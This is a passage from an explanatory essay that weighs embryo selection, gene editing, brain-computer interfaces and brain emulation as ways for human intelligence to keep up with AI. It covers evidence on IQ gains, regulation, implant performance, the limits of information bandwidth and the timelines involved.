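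Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated what embryo selection could achieve with the genetic scores then available. They simulated embryos by recombining the genomes of real people and applied a score that predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five. Adding more embryos helps little, since choosing from 1,000 would gain only about 1.7 times as much as choosing from ten. Better scores help more, because the gain doubles when R², the share of variation the score predicts, quadruples.

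Scores have since improved by about that much. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Comparing siblings reduces the influence of ancestry and home background, which can make a score look better at predicting intelligence than it is. Among siblings, the score's accuracy was equivalent to an R² of about 0.13, or a gain of about 5.8 points for the best of ten. But the intelligence test had only 13 questions, so luck affected people's results. After correction for this, the paper's estimates imply an R² of about 0.20 and a gain of about 7.3 points.

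The company Nucleus Genomics makes a similar claim for a score it already sells. It advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, this is the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos. The gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points.

| Estimate | R² | Gain from the best of ten |
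|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 0.50 (implied) | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.043 | about 3 points |
| *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* | 0.13, or 0.20 corrected | 5.8 points, or 7.3 corrected |
| Nucleus Genomics | 0.19 | 7.2 points |

Critics think the newest figures are too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and estimated that a score of this kind could add at most about six points when choosing from ten embryos. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, had earlier put the upper limit for common variants at nine. Much of the gap between six and seven points comes from the correction for noisy tests. The correction is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a person's ability rather than their luck on the day of the test. But because a company sells the score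 used in the 2026 paper, the paper doesn't fully disclose how it works, and outsiders can't rebuild it to check.

Nobody has checked any of these predictions on selected children either. News of the first baby chosen by polygenic score came in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, so the oldest are still in primary school. Any one family's result could also differ widely from the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a score with an R² of 0.15, close to today's scores. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of about 106. But even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured the whole genetic contribution, the 95% range would be 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

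For institutions, the effect on a whole generation matters more, and it would be tiny. IVF produces roughly 95,000 American babies a year, about 2.6% of births. If each were chosen as the best of ten embryos and gained 7.2 IQ points, the average IQ of all children born that year would rise by less than 0.2 points. The effect would be larger at the top, where selection would raise the number of IVF children with an IQ above 145 from about 130 to about 560. But nearly 5,000 American children born each year reach that level anyway.

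### Who can stop a company from selling it

Regulators have placed few limits on this market. Screening embryos for IQ is legal in the United States, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025. That December, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) concluded that polygenic screening wasn't ready for clinical use, even for disease, and opposed any use of it to select nonmedical traits.

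In September 2026, 15 months after the launch, the National Advertising Division found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. The division is a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, so it could only recommend changes, and Nucleus said it would appeal, The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reported. The company was still offering intelligence predictions in December, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

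Many customers may not mind the doubts. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports an American study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for nonmedical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

### Editing genes

Selection can only pick from the embryos two parents produce, while editing could in principle give an embryo variants that neither parent has. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling one gene, but the edits were imperfect. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody is known to have edited a baby for intelligence, which would require changing hundreds or thousands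 of variants that each have a tiny effect.

The law is also much stricter on editing than on selection. Since late 2015, Congress has used the FDA's yearly budget to stop the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Britain forbids clinics to implant edited embryos. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

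Editing the cells of people already born is legal, and doctors do it. American and British regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023 that edits a patient's blood stem cells outside the body. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease using an edit that they and their colleagues had designed for him alone, in about six months. Adults who wanted to become more intelligent would need edits in a large share of their brain cells, which are harder to reach than blood or liver cells. tsvibt says that editing tools damage some DNA, that many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and that the periods in childhood when the brain learns most easily have passed. His optimistic guess is that such a treatment, which doesn't exist, could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

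He puts most of his hope in making a baby from a cell with a very large number of favourable genetic variants. One proposed route is iterated embryo selection, which would carry out several generations of selection in the laboratory. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and repeat. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Japanese researchers bred mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but nobody has reported a human birth from eggs made from stem cells.

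A genetic score that predicts about 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about one-third with it (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). If scientists could raise a cell's score by ten standard deviations, the child's expected IQ would rise by about a third as many, 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. That is less than half of the seven standard deviations he wants. To reach seven with the same score, they would have to raise it by 21 standard deviations or start with unusually gifted parents. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the range in which researchers measured them, which nobody has tested.

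Evolution gives another reason for caution. If a simple change could have made our ancestors cleverer without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made it already. Supporters call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose enhanced intelligence fades. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but it is hardly a danger in a rich country today.

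The unsolved problem, he says, is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA determine which genes a cell uses, and a heavily altered cell would need the right marks to develop into a healthy baby. Scientists don't fully understand what those marks are or how to produce them.

### The years it takes to grow up

A child from an embryo implanted today would be born in late August 2027, just after the AI Futures Project's median date for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The child would be under two even on the later date from the slower variant of the project's model.

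Hawking allowed 18 years for genetic engineering to show a benefit, but an 18-year-old would still have to learn enough to do research or run an agency. Embryo selection therefore takes 20 to 25 years to produce an adult who can help. Stronger methods need more research first. If that research took ten years, and the children were such prodigies that they did important work at 20, the total would be 30 years. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double 100 times in that period, though the trend can't meaningfully be extrapolated that far. For time horizons to grow only 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings, AI would have to progress at a tenth of its present speed for all 30 years.

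AI could shorten the research. If it cut those ten years to one, the total would fall to 21 years, most of it childhood, which AI can't speed up. Only methods that work on adults avoid that limit, and the one that might have a large effect, gene editing in the brain, is the least developed.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants enhancement alongside AI, because enhanced children would arrive long after the decisions they were meant to improve, unless AI progress stalls on its own. Benson-Tilsen's belief that there was probably enough time is harder to hold now than it was in 2024. Yudkowsky's plan is more consistent, since it halts AI development first. But the halt would have to be worldwide and last for decades, far longer than the delay from any of the proposed waiting periods and caps.

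AI could also do some of the research that enhanced people would be needed for, without the wait for children to grow up. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents have already outperformed human researchers on one alignment problem, which was how to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. Supporters of enhancement can answer that somebody has to judge whether such work is sound, and that people shouldn't rely on an AI system's claim that it is safe. That is a fair reason to want more intelligent people, but the work needs judging now, before any enhanced children could grow up to do it.

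### Safety, consent and cost

Selecting for intelligence could also select for illness. Carmi Lab warned that genes linked to a higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of anorexia and autism. The 2026 sibling paper reported more reassuring results from a separate sample of American children aged nine and ten, in which those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and no more autistic traits. But most children that age are too young to have developed anorexia, and results for ordinary scores are weak evidence about a child with a score that no human has had.

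The only full test of genetically engineering children is to let them grow up. If regulators insisted on seeing the first engineered generation healthy at 20 before allowing a larger one, the wait would grow from 30 years to 50. Starting with small changes and testing on animals might save some of that time. Embryo selection needs less caution, because the parents could have had the same child by chance.

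Embryos, unlike adults who take a drug or volunteer for gene editing, can't consent to the risk. tsvibt concedes this and suggests that scientists could also select for exceptional health and sanity. Supporters can add that no child consents to its genes. Still, most children aren't conceived to solve a particular problem for everyone else. Those who were might choose other work, so a plan that depends on them would need to produce more of them than the problem required.

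The cost limits how many people could benefit. One round of IVF can cost up to $25,000 and most women need three to six, according to a Nucleus press release on Fitt Insider, so a baby can cost well over $75,000, not including genetic testing. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Governments could pay for everyone, as some already do for ordinary IVF.

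Cost matters less if the aim is to produce a small group of brilliant researchers. Benson-Tilsen guesses that building a suitable genome might cost about $100,000 once the technique exists. A thousand genomes would cost $100 million, which is little compared with what companies spend on AI. But if those thousand people were as much more intelligent than everyone else as he hopes, voters and officials would have to trust advice on AI that they couldn't check, just as they would with advice from a very capable AI system. He answers that enhanced people would still have human brains and human childhoods, so their values would probably stay close to other people's. That is an advantage over a machine, but clever people with ordinary human values can still mislead the public.

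## The case for joining brains to computers

Enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up, but a surgeon can give an adult a brain implant in a few hours. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Several people who build AI think humans will eventually have to merge with it to keep up, and some are paying to develop these devices.

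### Reasons to merge

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the main problem is slow output. People take in a lot through their eyes but can answer only by speaking or moving their fingers. In February 2017 he said that merging brains with computers was "mostly about bandwidth", the speed of the connection between the two (Fortune, 2017). In August 2024 he estimated that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while AI could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said even a friendly AI would get bored talking to people, because it would be "like talking to a tree". He thought Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in about five years.

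In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk warned that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming cleverer than them, and that AI might do the same to humans. Neuralink's long-term aim was therefore "symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

Sam Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" focuses more on conflict than on speed. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it is safer for humans and AI to become one team. According to The Nation (2026), he wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge successfully. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) Altman thought the merge had already begun because people let their phones and social media feeds direct much of what they do. He also thought it might not need electrodes, since a close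 friendship with a chatbot could count.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that AI would reach human level by 2029. He expects that in the 2030s, robots the size of blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect its outer layers to external computers. He expects this to make people a million times more intelligent by 2045. His forecast extrapolates from the long exponential growth of computing power, but nobody has built such robots.

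A fast link would directly provide only the quicker communication Musk wants. It wouldn't by itself give people and AI the same aims or make anyone think faster.

### From electrodes to a moving cursor

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, an American paralysed from the neck down, who received his implant in January 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. Most academic groups have instead used small chips covered in rows of stiff needles.

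When a neuron near an electrode fires, its voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. The implant amplifies these spikes and counts them many times a second. To calibrate the software, the patient watches a cursor move and imagines moving it. The software learns how the counts change with the intended direction, and the simplest version then calculates

v = W r

where r is the list of spike counts, W a table of learned weights and v the cursor's velocity. One neuron might fire more when the patient wants to go right, and another when he wants to go up. Each gives weak and noisy evidence, so more electrodes usually make the cursor more accurate. The signals also change from day to day, and the software has to adjust to them.

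To decode speech, surgeons place electrodes in the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. The patient tries to speak, and software estimates which of about 40 English speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then chooses the most likely words. This corrects many mistakes, but it can also produce a plausible word that the patient didn't intend.

### What the implants can do

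Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of his threads had pulled out of the brain. Musk said in the podcast that only about 10–15% of the electrodes worked, or roughly 100 to 150. Engineers rewrote the software, and Neuralink reported later in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second on a test in which he clicked on squares in a grid. The usual formula for such tests is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time in seconds

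where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 8 bits per second means about 49 correct clicks a minute. Neuralink's own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Arbaugh had therefore recovered most of the speed of a healthy person, but he hadn't passed it. Musk's second patient had about 400 working electrodes.

Devices outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead. Users transmitted less than half a bit per second with the headband, compared with about five or six with a mouse.

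The best results in speech come from people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman with ALS could communicate at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. The software used a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got almost a quarter of her words wrong. The following year Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported results from a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes implanted in his brain. The software got only 2.5% of his words wrong over more than eight months, though he spoke at about 32 words a minute.

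In 2025 the Davis researchers reported that the same man had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He held a full-time job with its help.

| Method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 5.9% of characters |
| Attempted speech, Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Attempted speech, Card and colleagues, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% of words |
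| The same man at home, 2025 | 56 | Under 1% in formal tests |
| Attempted typing, 2026 | 22 | None in 81% of test blocks |
| Fast typist | 120 | |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | |

Live in the Future's comparison includes the typing result from the BrainGate research group. Between 2023 and 2025, speech implants became far more accurate but no faster. That doesn't prove they have reached a speed limit, because the patients' disease slows the movements they attempt, and each of these speech results comes from one person.

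Another Davis study in 2025 turned the man's brain signals into a synthetic voice within about a fortieth of a second, letting him interrupt people and change his tone. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words. That year a Stanford group also decoded words that four people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The software sometimes picked up inner speech participants had not meant to share, so the researchers tried having them switch the decoder on by imagining a password.

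Brain implants can last for years. In 2023 BrainGate reported on 14 people who had kept theirs for an average of almost two and a half years. Between them, they had six serious medical problems related to the device, but no brain infections, and no one had to have the implant removed for safety reasons. That risk may be acceptable for someone who can't speak, but it is much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to send emails faster.

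### Trials and money

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had let it start LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. Dent (2026) reported the decision the next day in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A pivotal trial tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell, and the FDA has not approved the implant itself. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work, but the company didn't say how many would join LINK or how long it would last.

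Altman helped found a competitor, Merge Labs. It raised about $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Altman runs OpenAI, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal. Merge Labs wants to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of pushing electrodes into brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says such interfaces will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI.

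These companies can have a useful product without proving that people can merge with AI. Musk said that repairing damage comes first, and that Neuralink might consider enhancing healthy people once thousands of patients had used its implants for years with minimal risk. Neuralink has had only a few dozen recipients in almost three years, so that point is still a long way off. But Musk also wanted to give paralysed patients a faster connection than healthy people have. Fortune (2024) reported his forecast that someone with an implant would outperform a professional video game player within a year or two. An implant might beat a healthy body here because it can read an intended movement some hundredths of a second before the hand moves, but reacting slightly sooner doesn't help anyone understand what an AI system is doing.

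### Writing information into the brain

A merger would also need signals to travel from the computer to the brain. The cochlear implant is the oldest successful device that does this, and it has given hearing to more than a million people. It stimulates the hearing nerve with about 20 electrodes, and users often need months to learn to understand what they hear.

Restoring sight is harder. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, wrote in 2024 that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. But in a trial of the Prima implant published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people followed for a year could see meaningfully better. Its maker has raised $230 million to bring it to market, BioWorld reports. Neuralink wants to help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work by stimulating the visual part of the brain directly. Neuralink's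 *Clinical Trials* lists a trial of this approach as upcoming, after a first implant in a blind cat.

These devices supply raw sensations, which the brain learns to interpret. To write a fact into a brain, engineers would have to know which of its connections to change and by how much. Nobody knows that, and two people who know the same fact store it in different sets of neurons.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why skills would be difficult too. A pianist's skill depends on her hands, muscles and sense of touch as well as her brain. If engineers copied her brain activity into someone else's brain, it would not match that person's fingers. Jiang thinks that stimulation could speed up practice, though not replace it, by giving better feedback. In a 2021 experiment, a paralysed man did tasks with a robotic arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain gave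 him a sense of touch.

Each added thread of electrodes also displaces brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one possible way to avoid this, though a patent doesn't show that a method works in people. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it. A computer would send signals to the new neurons with light and read their activity with a camera or electrodes.

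### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that they don't. It reviews almost a century of measurements and estimates that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If someone picked at random from 26 letters and a space, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. But English is predictable. The average information in a character is

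H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next character. If the next letter is 90% certain and has only one alternative, it carries just 0.47 bits. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the average for English at roughly one bit. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, so with five characters to a word

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Slow fingers could explain this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. It could have been in any of about 2⁶⁵ positions, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, and the speed of his hands didn't limit that rate.

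The senses take in far more information than people use. Each light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye collect about 1.6 billion bits per second. People use only about one in every 100 million of those bits, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why the ratio is so large.

The same method roughly confirms Musk's figure of less than one bit per second over a whole day. People speak about 16,000 words a day, and at five bits a word that is 0.9 bits per second. The average is low mostly because people sleep, listen and keep quiet, which an implant wouldn't change.

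### Criticisms of the estimate

Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about five bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists 39 for speech in 17 languages but about 13 for listening to English, partly because researchers differ in how much they subtract for predictability. Estimates for the senses vary even more. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, while *The restless brain* puts it at about one million. *The restless brain* also cites estimates of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness, so the gap between the senses and awareness is still enormous.

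Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and writing a law or checking an AI system's work depends on such tasks.

Psychologists have long had reason to be careful with such numbers. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Shannon himself was uneasy about how other fields were borrowing his theory. The theory measures how many messages someone could have sent, not what any of them means, so a president's decision on whether to launch a missile is at most one bit.

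Jiang raises the objection that could help Musk most. The measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the muscles. The size of that stream is still unknown, but the speedcubing and memory results suggest it isn't huge. If it were, people should be able to absorb a cube or a list of digits much faster than they do.

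### Whether a faster connection would help

By the typing formula, speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second. If conscious thought runs at 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, a perfect implant would be less than four times as fast as talking, and Musk's megabit per second would be 20,000 times faster than thought. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant.

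Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that implants still need to record the brain in detail. He compares them to a speed camera, which has to take a sharp photograph to capture a number plate only a few characters long. He also argues that people want to see their children's faces, not hear a computer describe them. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't suggest that a healthy person would think or decide faster with one. Angle agrees that slow thinking undermines the idea that human minds are held back mainly by their bodies.

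Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves, and much smaller ones later. Decoders may learn to predict what someone is about to say, but people have many half-formed words and impulses they would never endorse. A person has to choose and confirm a thought before it counts as a statement, a vote or an order, and that takes conscious attention. A minister couldn't reasonably be held to a remark her implant picked up while she was still making up her mind.

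In most institutions, communication is also a small part of the work. Suppose an official spends 50 minutes reading and thinking about an AI-written draft and 10 minutes dictating changes. An implant that eliminated the dictation would save 10 minutes of that hour.

### A fast partner and a slow one

Suppose a person can properly consider 20 decisions an hour, and an AI system joined to their brain can make 2,000. If the person must approve every decision, the pair makes 20 an hour and loses to a rival that has removed the human. If the AI acts without approval, the person considers 1% of the decisions, and that share halves each time the AI doubles its speed. A faster connection between brain and computer changes neither result, because the person can still consider only 20 decisions an hour.

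Chess players have already tried teaming up with computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. As programs improved, human partners had less and less to add, and overruling the program usually made the move worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better alone and worsen them when the AI was. Those experiments didn't involve implants, but the people's weakness was judging when to trust the AI, which a faster connection wouldn't fix.

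Musk suggests that humans could be the "source of will" for AI. In his account, the thinking part of the brain already serves older, simpler parts that drive our desire for food, sex and comfort, even though it is much more intelligent. Phones and computers are a third layer that serves both. AI could become a much stronger version of that layer, with people still supplying the purpose.

If people's role is to set goals for AI systems, the case for a high-speed link is weaker. At ten bits per second, a person could convey 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, or about 58,000 words, the length of a short novel. That is plenty for describing goals. The difficulty is checking whether a system has done what people meant, and sending instructions faster doesn't help with that.

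The brain also might not control its third layer. The older parts of the brain developed alongside the thinking part and share its blood supply, whereas a company would own and update the AI. If that AI could write to the brain as well as read it, the company, a hacker or the AI itself might change what the person wants. A connection alone therefore wouldn't make humans and AI the single team Altman describes. Developers would still have to make the AI trustworthy before anyone could sensibly connect it to their brain.

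### Growing together

Supporters can reply that all this describes an early, clumsy merger. A person might get an implant in youth and use it for decades, while the AI learned their habits and took on more of their thinking. The boundary between them would blur, as it has with literacy, and the person might come to regard the artificial part as their own. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster, and that strictly limiting AI instead would require unprecedented surveillance.

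This proposal answers the objection about bandwidth because it adds capacity for thought rather than a better way to express it. But it needs devices that can write complex information into the brain, which nobody knows how to build, and people would need decades to get used to them. It also leaves open who would be in charge. If the artificial part did 99.9% of the thinking, it might keep the person's name and memories but act on its own conclusions.

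### Copying the whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would replace the slow biological brain with software. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to copy its neurons and their connections, then run the copy on a computer. If the copy ran 1,000 times faster than the original, a rate of 10 bits per second would become 10,000.

Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, but nearly 40 years later nobody could reproduce all its behaviour from the map. In October 2024 a large collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons control some of the fly's feeding and grooming. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about the size of a grain of sand, which contains roughly 500 million connections.

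A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. A wiring map also doesn't record how strong each connection is or how it changes as the brain learns. Scanning at this level of detail requires cutting the brain into thin slices.

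*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* (2026) estimates that people may be able to emulate a brain around 2040. It counts the brain's cells and the molecules in each cell that might perform computations (at least 10 million), then calculates how many operations they carry out per second. This kind of calculation can help estimate when computers will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know what software to run on them.

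AI already traces neurons through the images and could make emulation possible sooner. But that AI would exist before the first emulated person, so institutions would have to control it without emulated people's help. Emulation also wouldn't speed up the person who was scanned. The fast copy would live in a computer owned by someone else, who could switch it off or duplicate it, and everyone with an ordinary brain would still think at the old speed.
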